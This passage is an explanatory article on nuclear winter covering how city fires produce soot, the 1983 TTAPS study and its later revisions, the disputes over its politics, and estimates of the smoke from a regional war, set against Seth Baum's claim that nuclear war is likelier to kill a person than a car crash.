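# Nuclear winter, and whether nuclear war is likelier to kill you than a road crash

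## What is nuclear winter, and what is being compared with road deaths?

Nuclear winter is the lasting cooling and darkening of the Earth's surface that would follow a nuclear war if smoke from burning cities reached the upper atmosphere and blocked sunlight. Radioactivity does not cause it. Crops would fail from lack of warmth, light and rain, and some scientists expect the resulting famine to kill far more people than the bombs. The name goes back to a 1983 study by five scientists whose initials spell TTAPS.

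In December 2014 Seth Baum, who directs a small research group called the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, told a conference of 158 governments in Vienna that, on average, each of us is more likely to die from nuclear war than from a car crash. Baum wrote in the institute's *January Newsletter* (2015) that he aimed to give the audience a sense of urgency.

Governments count road deaths every year, so the chance of dying in a crash comes from a simple division. There is no such count for nuclear war, so anyone who wants a figure has to estimate how likely a nuclear war is in a given year and what share of people it would kill, then multiply the two. Baum has acknowledged how little anyone knows about either. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, Baum contrasted the large data set on car crashes with the single nuclear war in history,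 and explained that this was why a paper on the probability of nuclear war gave no number for it. On the share of people killed, Baum (2015) wrote in *The Risk of Nuclear Winter*, five months after Vienna, that nobody knows how severe the consequences for humanity would be. The claim could still be true, because the product can be larger than the road figure even when both estimates are very uncertain, provided that the low guesses are high enough. But the comparison depends on those guesses, and nuclear winter matters because it could enormously change the estimated share of people killed.

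### From detonation to famine

*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies report requested by the US Congress, sets out the whole chain of cause and effect, starting with the choice of targets. The committee of scientists that wrote it proposed four cases for future modelling: a single detonation, and exchanges of 150, 400 and 2,000 warheads. The targets matter as well as the number of warheads, because a missile silo in open country has much less around it to burn than a city centre.

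A nuclear explosion gives off a pulse of heat that can start fires kilometres away. The blast wave then breaks open buildings and vehicles, which starts more fires in the wreckage. The blast can also blow flames out, and fire scientists do not understand well how these two effects balance. Where there is plenty to burn and many fires start at once, they may merge into a firestorm, a mass fire whose rising hot air draws in strong winds from all sides. Because the winds blow inward, a firestorm hardly spreads, but it burns nearly everything inside its edge and sends its smoke up in one tall column. Hiroshima had a firestorm. The fire at Nagasaki was only about a quarter as large. The National Academies suggest this may be because there was less fuel, firebreaks stood in the way, and hills shielded part of the city from the heat.

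The part of the smoke that matters most is soot, also called black carbon: the black particles that absorb sunlight. Much of the rest is organic matter that absorbs less. To estimate how much a fire gives off, the National Academies borrow a formula that Seiler and Crutzen devised in 1980 for burning vegetation:

soot made = area burned × fuel per square metre × fraction of the fuel that burns × soot per kilogram burned

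Scientists measure the soot in teragrams (Tg), and one teragram is a million tonnes. Suppose, for illustration, that one weapon burns 10 square kilometres of a city with 20 kilograms of fuel on each square metre, which is near the top of the range of 14 to 21 kilograms that one survey found for American cities. Suppose also that half the fuel burns and that each kilogram burned gives 10 grams of soot. Then 100,000 tonnes of material burns and makes 1,000 tonnes of soot, so a thousand such fires would make 1 Tg. A district with ten times the fuel on each square metre would make ten times the soot. If the area, the fuel per square metre, the share that burns and the soot per kilogram were all twice as high as assumed here, the fire would make sixteen times the soot.

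How much the soot cools the planet depends heavily on how high it rises. The lowest layer of the atmosphere, the troposphere, extends to about 7 kilometres at the poles and between 16 and 20 at the equator, and nearly all weather happens in it. Air there generally gets colder with height, so warm air from below can keep rising, and as it cools, its moisture condenses into cloud and rain. Some smoke particles get inside cloud droplets and come down with them, and falling rain sweeps up others. Particles that take up water readily last about a week. Most smoke that stays at these heights returns to the ground within days or weeks, too soon to cool the planet much.

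In the stratosphere, the layer above the troposphere, ozone absorbs sunlight and warms the air, so temperature rises with height. Air that starts to rise soon becomes colder and heavier than the air around it and sinks back. With very little vertical mixing and almost no rain in such dry air, particles are left to sink slowly under gravity. According to figures reprinted by the National Academies, a particle a thousandth of a millimetre across falls about 3 metres a day through still air at ground-level pressure, and one a tenth as wide falls about 8 centimetres. Particles fall somewhat faster in the thin air of the stratosphere, but the difference is too small to matter much. Volcanic particles at those heights typically last from one to several years, while a slow circulation, which takes about three years to turn over, carries air up in the tropics and down nearer the poles.

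Soot may outlast them because it is black. Sunlight heats the soot, which warms the air around it, and the warmed air rises and carries the soot with it. This is called self-lofting. Satellites tracked smoke from the Australian wildfires as it climbed from 14 to 30 kilometres between January and March 2020, and modellers could reproduce that climb with smoke that was only about 2.5 percent black carbon. Self-lofting can carry soot into the stratosphere from just below it and then slow its fall. Models disagree about how long the soot would stay there. The National Academies compare models that all start with 5 Tg, and the time for the stratospheric soot to shrink to 37 percent of its starting amount ranges from two or three years in one model to about eight in another.

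All that time the soot is blocking light. Physicists measure how much by optical depth, a number without units that rises with the amount of absorbing and scattering material in the way. For a beam of sunlight coming straight down,

fraction of the beam that gets through = exp(−optical depth)

An optical depth of 1 lets through 37 percent of the beam, and an optical depth of 2 lets through 14 percent. So twice the soot gives twice the optical depth but nothing like twice the darkness, since the first unit removes 63 percent of the original beam and the second only another 23. Very large amounts of soot therefore do less extra harm per tonne than small ones. (The formula covers only the direct beam from overhead. When the sun is low the light crosses the layer at a slant and loses more, while scattered light makes good some of the loss at the ground.)

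With less sunlight, land cools quickly. The sea cools far more slowly but may stay cold for years after the smoke has gone. Less water evaporates from the cooler surface, so rainfall patterns begin to change within about two weeks. Frost is the main threat to farming, because crops need a long enough run of frost-free days to ripen, as Max Roser explains in Our World in Data's *Nuclear weapons*.

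How many people die after a failed harvest depends on how people respond, which climate models cannot predict. People might eat down their stocks, switch to other foods and keep trading, or they might hoard and fight. In *Reflections on the Risk Analysis of Nuclear War*, Baum (2018) traces how food shortages could also bring epidemics and the loss of law and order, which would kill people who had enough to eat.

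CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), which announces a Stanford University lecture by Brian Toon, one of the TTAPS authors, indicates how much this last part of the chain could add. It says that the explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people, and that environmental change and the breakdown of society together could kill ten times as many. These figures describe what could happen, and they come from a scientist who has long argued that the danger is grave. The factor of ten also combines deaths from social collapse with deaths from the cold. The announcement says that deaths from blast and burns are fairly easy to compute, but that those from environmental change are hard to predict. The National Academies' committee likewise found that uncertainty builds up at every step from weapons to society, and that it is greatest for the fires and their smoke near the start and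 for human behaviour at the end.

### Which wars count as accidental

The claim in Vienna was about nuclear war from any cause, but much of the research on the likelihood of nuclear war has a narrower scope. An accidental nuclear war begins through a false alarm, a technical fault, an unauthorised act or a misreading, without a prior decision to start one. In a deliberate war, a government that knows it is not under nuclear attack decides to strike first. In escalation, two states already in a crisis or a conventional war respond to each other's moves until one uses a nuclear weapon, which neither had intended at the outset.

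Baum's 2018 paper turns a distinction of this kind into an equation. In words:

yearly rate of nuclear war = (provocations per year × chance that one leads to an intentional first strike) + (false beliefs of being under attack per year × chance that one leads to a launch)

In the second bracket, a government launches a first strike believing that it is retaliating. Escalation goes in the first bracket, even when the confusion of battle made matters worse without any decision by national leaders, because a government still knowingly chooses to strike first. A rogue officer's detonation goes in the second because it could persuade a country that it is under attack.

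Other authors draw the line elsewhere, and Anthony Barrett has drawn it in two different places. He wrote a paper with Baum and Kelly Hostetler on "inadvertent" war between the United States and Russia. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *New Paper*, that paper uses the word only for cases in which one country mistakes a false alarm for a real attack and launches what it thinks is a counterattack. *False Alarms, True Dangers* (Barrett, 2016), published by the research organisation RAND, also includes misreading an event as a provocation, and it counts the escalation of a conventional conflict near Russia's borders as one pathway to inadvertent war. Some cases would be hard to classify under any scheme. If a radar fault during a tense standoff leads to a launch that the same fault would not have caused in a quiet year, the war has two causes, and an analyst could file it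 under either.

This matters when someone reuses a published probability. Surveys of experts and public forecasts often ask about nuclear war of any size and from any cause. Baum reviewed the literature on mathematical models and found that most cover particular scenarios, such as false alarms or a repeat of the Cuban missile crisis, and that the one attempt to estimate the total probability had serious methodological weaknesses. An all-causes figure overstates the chance of accidental nuclear war, while a figure for false alarms alone leaves out much of the risk that the comparison with car crashes is meant to include.

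### Expected mortality and the micromort

The quantity to set beside road deaths is expected mortality, the yearly chance of an event multiplied by the share of people it would kill:

expected mortality = yearly chance of the event × share of people killed

The results are small decimals, which are easier to read in micromorts. A micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death. For example, if an event has a 1 percent chance of happening in any year and would kill 1 percent of people, its expected mortality is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, which is 100 micromorts a year, or one chance in ten thousand.

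In a world of eight billion people, that comes to an average of 800,000 deaths a year, but nearly every year would have no deaths from this cause, and then one year would have 80 million. The formula also gives 100 micromorts both for an event with a yearly chance of 0.1 percent that kills a tenth of humanity and for one with a yearly chance of 0.02 percent that kills half. If nuclear winter raises the share killed tenfold, expected mortality also rises tenfold, even though the war is no more likely.

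Many estimates of the chance of nuclear war cover a decade or a century, so they have to be converted to a yearly chance. A steady 1 percent chance each year adds up to about a 63 percent chance of at least one nuclear war in a hundred years. The total is below 100 percent because it counts only the first war. An estimate of the share of the world's people killed should be compared with the world average for road deaths, and an estimate for Americans with the American average.

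The easiest mistake is to multiply the chance of one kind of war by the death toll of another. In an invented example, a small nuclear war has a 0.9 percent chance of happening each year and would kill 0.1 percent of people, while a huge one has a 0.1 percent chance and would kill 20 percent. Calculating the risk from each war separately and adding the results gives 9 + 200 = 209 micromorts a year, nearly all of it from the rarer war. Multiplying the 1 percent chance of any nuclear war by the death toll of the huge one gives 2,000 micromorts, almost ten times too many.

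## What did the 1983 TTAPS study find, and how well did it hold up?

Until 1982 the scientists who studied the worldwide effects of nuclear war worried about fallout, damage to the ozone layer and dust. A few reports from the 1960s mentioned that smoke might disturb the climate, but nobody had calculated the effect. Then the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences asked two atmospheric chemists, Paul Crutzen and John Birks, to review what a war would do to the air. Sunlight drives much of the chemistry they wanted to model, and they realised that smoke from burning forests and cities would block it. Crutzen and Birks (1982), in *The Atmosphere after a Nuclear War*, estimated that the noon sunlight reaching the ground would fall by at least half, and possibly to less than a hundredth of normal. They based this on forest fires, assuming that a million square kilometres would burn. They suspected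 that cities and oil stores would make even more smoke, but they did not calculate how much, or estimate how far temperatures would fall.

The five TTAPS authors took up both questions. Richard Turco had studied the effects of nuclear weapons for years. Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman and James Pollack worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Carl Sagan was an astronomer at Cornell who had studied dust storms on Mars. They already had computer models of how volcanic dust affects the climate. In *Nuclear Winter*, an article for the newspaper supplement *Parade*, Sagan (1983) wrote that these models gave a cooling of a fraction of a degree after a major eruption, in good agreement with measurements. This was only somewhat reassuring, because a model that is accurate for dust could still be well off for soot. Mineral dust mostly scatters sunlight, and much of the scattered light still reaches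 the ground, while soot absorbs it.

It was Turco who coined the phrase "nuclear winter", according to Physics Today's *Atmospheric calculations suggest a nuclear winter*.

### From warheads to temperatures

In *Nuclear winter*, Turco, Toon and colleagues (1983) estimated how much dust and smoke a hypothetical nuclear war would produce, modelled how the particles would move through the air, and from that calculated how much sunlight and heat would get through.

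The TTAPS study's baseline case was a war with 10,400 explosions totalling 5,000 megatons, where one megaton is the explosive force of a million tonnes of TNT. Surface bursts, which throw up soil, made up 57 percent of the explosive power, and a fifth of the total fell on cities and industry. The researchers also ran several dozen variants, from 100 to 25,000 megatons.

The surface bursts in the baseline raised 960 Tg of dust, only part of it fine enough and high enough to matter for long. For the smoke, the five multiplied area, fuel and smoke per kilogram, much as in the formula for soot given earlier, and then took off a share for rain that falls out of the fire's own cloud. Barbara Levi and Tony Rothman laid out the inputs two years later in a review for physicists, Levi and Rothman, in *Nuclear winter*:

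| Baseline war | Inner city | Outer city | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area burned (square kilometres) | 12,000 | 228,000 | 500,000 |
| Fuel burned (kilograms per square metre) | 100 | 15 | 5 |
| Smoke per kilogram burned (grams) | 23 | 45 | 32 |
| Share left after early rain | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Smoke left in the air (Tg) | 14 | 115 | 81 |

Smouldering fires bring the total to about 225 Tg. More than half of it comes from the outer parts of cities, which have much less fuel per square metre than the centres but cover nearly twenty times the area. The result therefore depends heavily on how much city area burns, and the baseline figure for that was on the high side. Levi and Rothman pointed out that to burn that much, both sides would have to spread 1,000 megatons evenly over virtually every city of more than 100,000 people in the developed world. Real war plans aim many warheads at the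 same area, and by the fifth warhead on a district there is little left to burn. One American government study had as many as 60 aimed at Moscow.

The five scientists next used a model that tracked how particles stick together, sink and wash out. Most of the smoke started in the troposphere, but they assumed that firestorms would develop in the inner 5 percent of the burned city area, with plumes as high as 19 kilometres. They also assumed that all the particles spread evenly over the Northern Hemisphere at once, although the war itself would take time and winds would need several weeks to carry the particles that far.

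The last step was a one-dimensional model of a column of air. It calculated the temperature at each height from the sunlight coming down, the heat going up and the mixing of air between levels. The planet in the model was all land, with no winds to bring in warmer air, no day or night, and no seasons. The starting temperature was an average over the year and the hemisphere.

*Nuclear winter* reports in its abstract that, for many simulated wars of several thousand megatons, light fell to a few percent of normal and land temperatures fell to between -15 and -25°C. In the baseline case, the temperature reached a low of -23°C about three weeks after the war, and it took three months to climb back above freezing. In the model, smoke caused the deep cold and dust prolonged it. With dust alone, the temperature dropped by at most 7 degrees but was still several degrees below normal after 300 days.

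The same abstract calls the results "necessarily imprecise", and one reason was the effect of the oceans. The TTAPS team reran the model column with water at the bottom and estimated that real oceans would make the cooling about 30 percent smaller in the middle of continents and 70 percent smaller near coasts. That would reduce the baseline's maximum drop of about 35 degrees to some 25 degrees inland and 10 at the coast. The headline temperatures do not include this correction. In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, a policy essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan wrote that air circulation might also reduce the northern cooling by some 30 percent, but he set that aside "to provide a small margin of safety". He also set aside effects that could make things worse, such as smoke lasting longer in the dry upper troposphere. A margin of safety is sensible in the design of a bridge, but it biases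 an estimate of what would happen, and most readers of a newspaper supplement would not have known it was there.

### The 100-megaton attack

The result that surprised people most was for a war with a fiftieth of the explosive power of the 5,000-megaton baseline. In this scenario, 1,000 warheads of 100 kilotons each explode in the air over city centres, and only the centres burn. This produces about 60 percent as much smoke as the baseline and keeps land below freezing for two months instead of three.

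Physics explains some of this. The amount of smoke depends on what burns, and even in the baseline case, the fifth of the explosive power that hit cities and industry produced about 60 percent of the smoke. The city attack also kept the average optical depth above 2 for weeks, so little light was left for the larger war's extra smoke to block. The meteorologist Richard Lindzen said at a seminar that it would hardly matter whether the optical depth was 3 or 30.

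The rest comes from a change of inputs. Levi and Rothman found that, for this case alone, the TTAPS team doubled the fuel per square metre, doubled the share of a city that counts as its centre, and more than doubled the share of burned material that stays up as smoke. Together these choices increased the smoke nearly tenfold, from the roughly 15 Tg that the baseline's values would have produced to about 135 Tg. The higher inputs may be defensible for the densest districts, but using them for only one of the two wars makes the comparison uneven, and they explain much of the small war's near-equal cold.

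The study's 100-megaton attack was still large in human terms. Sagan described it as the burning of 100 major city centres. Levi and Rothman calculated that the burned area equals a tenth of the area of about 1,000 cities, home to more than 500 million people. The physicist Russell Seitz, a persistent critic of the theory, attacked it in a *Wall Street Journal* article, *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'* (1986). He quotes Sagan as giving "a pure tactical war, in Europe, say" as an example of a 100-megaton exchange. A battlefield war of that size would not come close to the conditions assumed in the study.

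### Sagan's threshold

Sagan used the city attack to estimate how many weapons the world could safely keep. He put the climatic threshold at roughly 100 Tg of smoke injected more or less at once, which he equated with a few hundred explosions over cities. He wrote that the effects would be minor below this threshold and would rapidly grow severe above it. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), a history from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, gives his limit for the whole world as between 500 and 2,000 warheads, or 1 to 4 percent of the close to 50,000 weapons then in the American and Soviet arsenals.

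Sagan argued that a small nuclear war would be almost impossible to contain, even if nobody wanted a large one, because communications fail and frightened people have minutes to decide. Attacks on military industry would burn cities even if nobody aimed at the inhabitants, because cities contain the factories, refineries and railways. If leaders cannot promise to keep a war small, the only firm protection is an arsenal too small to cause nuclear winter even if every weapon explodes. He wanted nuclear winter to be impossible, "independent of the vicissitudes of leaders, institutions and machines".

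It is doubtful that there is a threshold, or that counting warheads is a way to measure it. Scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, described a more gradual effect in *Global Atmospheric Effects of Nuclear War* (1985). Below about 50 Tg of smoke, they expected mainly regional cooling. Above about 300 Tg, the cold and dark could cover much of both hemispheres, and more smoke would prolong the effects without making them much worse. In between, where the TTAPS baseline lies, the outcome depended strongly on the season, the height of the smoke and how quickly it spread. The amount of smoke also depends on the targets, since a thousand warheads over city centres could make far more than several thousand on missile silos in the prairie. Cutting the number of warheads makes the worst case less severe, which was Sagan's point, but the number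 is little help in predicting the effects of an actual war.

An opponent could accept the science and draw the opposite conclusion about policy. Howard Maccabee, a physician who had led the civil defence group Doctors for Disaster Preparedness, argued in Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) that if burning cities are the problem, governments should build more accurate weapons, aim them away from cities and invest in missile defence.

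### How the cooling shrank

The first revision of the TTAPS findings came before the paper was published, when Michael MacCracken of Livermore presented his own results at a meeting in Erice, Sicily, in August 1983. He expected cooling of perhaps a few tens of degrees under the smoke in the middle of continents, and much less near coasts because of the heat stored in the sea. *An Assessment of Global Atmospheric Effects of a Major Nuclear Conflict*, an Air Force review by Muench, Banta and colleagues (1988), lists his range as 30 to 60 degrees, compared with 30 to 40 for TTAPS and 20 to 40 for a Soviet model by Vladimir Aleksandrov. The Livermore study therefore predicted less cooling than TTAPS near coasts, but as much or more in the interior.

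The agreement among these groups only partly confirms the TTAPS result, because their work tested its climate calculation but not its assumptions about smoke. Muench and colleagues noticed that the groups had used the same or similar figures for the smoke and how well it absorbs light. They had also all skipped the first days, when separate plumes rise and rain might wash some of the smoke out. With so much smoke overhead, every model was bound to predict cooling. The Livermore scientists themselves called the agreement "somewhat deceptive".

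In the National Research Council's *The Effects on the Atmosphere of a Major Nuclear Exchange* (1985), a National Academy of Sciences committee of 18 scientists re-examined how much smoke a nuclear war would produce. They assumed a war of 6,500 megatons with about 25,000 explosions, using half of all existing weapons. They estimated 180 Tg of smoke, but the range of 20 to 650 Tg was more important. Levi and Rothman combined their own ranges for each input and got 4 to 318 Tg. The low end of either range would mean regional cooling or hardly any, and the high end would mean darkness over much of the world. The committee concluded that a nuclear winter was a clear possibility, and such a wide range could hardly support a stronger conclusion.

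Forest fires soon became a smaller part of the predicted smoke. They had supplied 81 Tg of it in the TTAPS study, but in 1985 R. D. Small and B. W. Bush examined the vegetation around military targets and found 10 to 100 times less fuel than earlier studies had assumed. Many American missile fields lie among crops and prairie. Other scientists thought this went too far and raised the estimate about tenfold, according to *Recent Assessments of the Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War* (1986), a survey by Turco, one of the five TTAPS scientists. Even with the higher estimate, smoke from cities and oil was now the main concern.

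The Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE), an international body, made the broadest assessment. It said it sought a middle ground rather than the worst case. It assumed that rain would remove 30 to 50 percent of the smoke on the first day, and expected 50 to 150 Tg to remain, including about 30 Tg of black carbon. After a war between spring and early autumn, land under dense patches of smoke could cool by 20 to 40 degrees within days, but average summer temperatures across the northern mid-latitudes would drop to those of autumn or early winter. After a winter war, many places might have little more than an unusually hard season. TTAPS could not have shown this seasonal difference because it used a year-round average.

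In June 1986, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider of the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado published *Nuclear winter reappraised*, and people began to call the milder picture a "nuclear autumn". Their centre's global models included things the 1983 column model lacked, such as winds and oceans that give up heat to the air. The name stuck, and it did some harm because it sounds mild, though autumn weather in July would end production of many crops. Sagan had cited two agricultural scientists for the view that a drop of 12 to 15 degrees would by itself end wheat and corn production in the United States.

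Browne (1990), in *Nuclear winter theorists pull back*, reported that the five TTAPS scientists now expected a smaller drop in temperature than they had in 1983. Scouras and colleagues put the average cooling of land in the improved models of those years at 10 to 20 degrees, roughly a third to a little over half of the 35 degrees in the original baseline.

Turco did not accept that the early estimate had been so far off. He wrote in 1986 that, with "proper comparisons", the new temperature drops and the old ones are "very similar". He had a point, because the ocean corrections that he and his colleagues published in 1983 reduce the 35-degree drop to roughly 10 to 25 degrees, which is about where the later averages ended up. Much of the later reduction was a correction they had already made but left out of the headline figure. But the temperatures people would feel changed by more than this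 suggests, because they also depend on the starting temperature. A fall of 15 degrees from a yearly average of about 12 means frost, while the same fall from a summer average of, say, 22 leaves 7 degrees, which is ruinous for farming but above freezing.

One revision went the other way. TTAPS had most of the smoke in the troposphere, where it would wash out over weeks and months. In newer models it did not stay there. In one simulation of a July war, with 170 Tg of smoke released between 2 and 5 kilometres up, self-lofting carried part of the smoke to between 15 and 25 kilometres. After three weeks ten times as much was left as in a run without self-lofting, and in January three times as much. SCOPE accordingly allowed for smoke that stays up for a year or more and cools the globe by several degrees. (The burning oil wells of Kuwait would put part of this idea to a test in 1991.)

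### Was the study political?

Several critics thought that politics had shaped the study or its publicity. George Rathjens, who led the Council for a Livable World, an arms control group, called the publicity the worst "misrepresentation of science to the public in my memory". He is the most interesting of these critics because he is unlikely to have disliked the study's policy implications, and Sagan had thanked him for comments on the *Foreign Affairs* essay. The critical blog post *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016) collects his and other verdicts, including one that the TTAPS manuscript was "a political document rather than a scientific document". A letter to The Scientist's *Nuclear Winter Hysterics* page extended the charge to the earlier paper by Crutzen and Birks, which the writer saw as an aid to the antinuclear movement.

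The dates support part of the complaint. In April 1983 the organisers of a public conference hired a public relations firm, and the campaign eventually cost $100,000, according to Maccabee's article in *Reason*. Sagan's *Parade* article came out on October 30, the conference opened in Washington the next day, and *Science* did not publish the paper until December 23. The public therefore had the conclusions nearly eight weeks before most scientists could check them against the paper. But Sagan and his co-authors had circulated a draft that spring, and almost 100 scientists had gone through the findings at a closed meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in late April.

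The critics were right that some advocates' public claims went well beyond the paper. The biologist Paul Ehrlich told the Washington conference that there was "simply no question" about the long-term effects of a nuclear war of any size. Sagan treated the findings of the National Research Council's committee as an endorsement, but Jonathan Katz, a physicist and committee member, wrote to the *New York Times* that the committee had stressed very large uncertainties. John Maddox, the editor of *Nature*, wanted to put off talk of the consequences until scientists understood the assumptions better.

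It is harder to show that politics biased the calculation itself. The Air Force reviewers visited four laboratories in March 1984, including two that design nuclear weapons, and reported a unanimous view that the researchers had been "very responsible" and had chosen middle values where they had to guess. That fairly describes much of the baseline, but not its burned area or the 100-megaton attack, for which the changes to the inputs all increased the smoke. Livermore had little reason to help the disarmament movement, yet according to *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024), its own 1983 study also warned that a nuclear exchange could dramatically affect atmospheric temperature. Politics influenced how all sides received the findings. Soviet spokesmen used nuclear winter to argue against American ideas of limited nuclear war, and President Reagan used it to argue for missile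 defence. Scouras and colleagues add that some people doubted the science because they disliked the policy proposals.

Edward Teller, the physicist who had pressed for the hydrogen bomb, asked how smoke could stay in the troposphere for weeks or months when the water there rains out and evaporates again roughly once a week. The atmosphere holds about ten thousand times as much water as the 225 million tonnes of smoke in the study's baseline case.

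The quantity of water matters less than where it is and whether rain still forms. Sagan had written in *Foreign Affairs* that the TTAPS model already let rain remove smoke throughout the troposphere, and he thought the real upper troposphere might be drier than the model assumed. Warm smoke over cold ground would also stop air from rising and so suppress rain. Turco added in 1986 that the plumes of large fires would put most of their smoke above the zone where rain removes it quickly. The Air Force group, which began to report its results in 1985, ran a storm-cloud model five times to see how much smoke a fire's own rain would remove, and in most runs it was less than 5 percent. But at Livermore, Joyce Penner simulated the smoke from a one-megaton bomb and found that half of what reached the stratosphere soon sank back into the troposphere, while the rest had ample moisture to make rain.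 Teller had identified one of the largest unknowns in the subject, and SCOPE described its own assumption of 30 to 50 percent removal in similar terms. But most later work on rain and rising smoke made his conclusion that the smoke would soon be gone less likely.

Another common objection, based on the 1815 eruption of Tambora, is weaker. The volcano threw about 200 million tonnes of particles into the stratosphere, close to the weight of the TTAPS smoke, and the Northern Hemisphere cooled by only 0.4 to 0.7 degrees. Maccabee treated this as a natural experiment, but equal weights of volcanic particles and soot block different amounts of sunlight, which is also why the volcano models were a weak test. Tambora is a fair guide to the dust from a nuclear war, and TTAPS also found modest cooling from dust alone.

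### Which claims survived

By the early 1990s, nobody had refuted the TTAPS study's central idea that smoke from a large nuclear war could cool whole continents, including countries that took no part in the fighting. The view that smoke matters more than dust also held up, and the case for cities as the main source of smoke grew stronger once estimates of smoke from forests came down. Under thick smoke in summer, the interior of a continent could still cool by as much as TTAPS had calculated, at least for a time.

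The claim that land across the Northern Hemisphere would stay below freezing for months did not hold up as a general forecast, because the TTAPS model left out oceans and seasons. Later studies instead predicted freezing weather in some places and at some times, and average temperatures too low for many crops. The 100-megaton threshold did not hold up either, though it is still a useful reminder that the fuel in the target matters more than the size of the bombs. TTAPS probably underestimated how long the effects would last. In models since 2007, more of the danger comes from the years after the war than from the first freezing weeks.

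None of the revisions settled how much smoke a nuclear war would produce. The estimates for cities still rested on a few surveys of what American buildings contain, and on small fires in laboratories and deliberately burned woodland.

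## How much smoke would burning cities make?

The amounts of soot that scientists feed into their climate models run from 5 Tg, for a small war between India and Pakistan, to 150 Tg, for a war between the United States and Russia. All of them come from one multiplication. It is the soot formula given earlier with one more term, for the smoke that escapes the rain from the fire's own cloud:

soot = area burned × fuel per unit area × fraction of the fuel that burns × soot per kilogram burned × share that escapes early rain

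In *Atmospheric effects and societal consequences of regional scale nuclear conflicts* (2007), Toon, Turco and colleagues estimated how much smoke small nuclear weapons would produce in modern cities, and most later figures are based on theirs.

### What each term rests on

The estimate of the area burned comes from Hiroshima, where a bomb of about 15 kilotons burned about 13 square kilometres. Toon and colleagues assume that any weapon of that size would burn the same area in a city. In later work they assume the area is proportional to the yield, so 100 kilotons would burn about 87 square kilometres. Nagasaki, the only other case, does not fit this rule. Its bomb of about 21 kilotons should have burned about 18 square kilometres, but the fire covered only a little over 3.

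Nobody has surveyed what would burn in the centres of the world's big cities, so the researchers estimate the fuel from population. They assume 11 tonnes per person in the burned area, which covers timber, furniture, paper, plastics, asphalt roofing and stored fuel, at home and at work. One way to estimate this is to multiply the quantity of each material that rich countries produce in a year by the number of years it stays in use. For 1980 this gave 11.4 billion tonnes for 1.1 billion people, or about 10 tonnes each, with an error of about a third either way. A separate survey of American land use gave between 8.7 and 17 tonnes per person, depending on how many people lived in the zones it covered.

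The rule can be checked in a few places. Central Hamburg, which burned in a firestorm in 1943, had about 20,000 people per square kilometre, so the rule gives 220 kilograms of fuel per square metre. Published estimates for Hamburg range from 120 to 470, and the most careful survey found 120 and 160 in two districts. For San Jose, a spread-out Californian city, the rule gives 15, and a count of buildings by type gives 9 to 13. The rule may instead underestimate fuel in American business districts. A study of three typical city centres found 230 to 630 kilograms per square metre, while the rule gives an average of only 120 for the fifty most crowded targets in the country. In rich countries, the rule seems to be accurate to within a factor of about two, though it is occasionally further off.

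For the fraction that burns, the 2007 paper simply takes all of it.

The amount of soot from each kilogram of fuel depends on the material. Wood made up 83 percent of the fuel in rich countries in 1980, but only about 1 percent of burning wood turns to soot. Oil products give 6 percent, plastics 8 and asphalt 10, so the remaining 17 percent of the fuel makes about 60 percent of the soot. The weighted average is 2 percent. Each value has a wide range (0.2 to 2 percent for wood). The average would be 0.8 percent if every value were at the low end of its range, and 3.5 percent if every value were at the high end. Modern buildings contain more plastic, which raises the average a little. Toon and colleagues calculated that doubling the plastic would add about an eighth to the soot.

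Finally, they assume that early rain removes 20 percent of the smoke. Thick smoke gives the water in a cloud so many particles to condense on that the droplets stay too small to fall, and aircraft have found smoke from Canadian forest fires in the stratosphere over Florida with little sign of losses on the way up. SCOPE had assumed 30 to 50 percent in the 1980s. The gap is smaller than it looks, because the climate model in *Rapidly expanding nuclear arsenals in Pakistan and India* (Toon, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) rains out more smoke over the following days, bringing the total loss before the stratosphere to 30 to 35 percent.

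### A hundred Hiroshima-sized weapons

Suppose 100 weapons of 15 kilotons each explode over districts with 25,000 people per square kilometre. That density is somewhat higher than wartime Hamburg's, and about what the 2007 paper implies for its fifty targets in Pakistan.

- Each square kilometre holds 25,000 × 11 tonnes, or 275,000 tonnes of fuel.
- Each weapon burns 13 square kilometres, or about 3.6 million tonnes.
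- The 100 weapons together burn about 358 million tonnes, which is 358 Tg.
- At 2 percent, this makes 7.2 Tg of soot.
- Early rain removes a fifth and leaves about 5.7 Tg.

The paper's tables show that its soot yield of 1.6 percent already allows for rain, so taking off another fifth at the last step counts the rain twice and gives 4.6 Tg. The paper's own total for such a war, based on a detailed population map, is 6.6 Tg, with 3.7 Tg from India, where the targets are more crowded, and 2.9 Tg from Pakistan.

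Halving either the fuel per person or the burned area would halve the soot to 2.9 Tg, and halving both would reduce it to 1.4 Tg. A real fire that covered half the area might still make more than half the soot, because it would burn the crowded middle. Varying the soot yields across their ranges gives 2.4 to 9.9 Tg.

Toon and colleagues describe their assumptions of complete burning and 20 percent rainout as giving upper limits on the smoke. They also estimated from vehicles per head, rubbish per head and carbon dioxide emissions that the amount of fuel per person in poorer cities might be a third to a half of the rich-country figure, but they left this correction out of their totals. Including it reduces the worked example to 1.9 to 2.9 Tg. However, cities have grown, and the same 100-weapon war produced 8.7 Tg when the researchers repeated the calculation with a population map for 2016.

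The 275 kilograms per square metre in this example is more than ten times the survey average for American cities. That survey covered the large areas, including suburbs, that Cold War weapons would have burned, whereas a small bomb over a crowded centre burns little outside it. This is why the 2007 paper finds about 100 times as much smoke per kiloton as earlier studies of all-out war. The result assumes that the bombs land on the most crowded districts, so it is of little use for estimating the smoke from a small war in which the targets are airfields.

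### Would a concrete city burn?

The most obvious objection is that many modern cities are built of concrete, brick and steel. In Tehran, for instance, about two thirds of the buildings are unreinforced masonry with little wood in them. Toon and colleagues reply that the fuel is in the buildings' contents. Indian offices hold about 19 kilograms of fuel per square metre on each floor, much the same as British ones, and taller buildings hold more because they have more floors.

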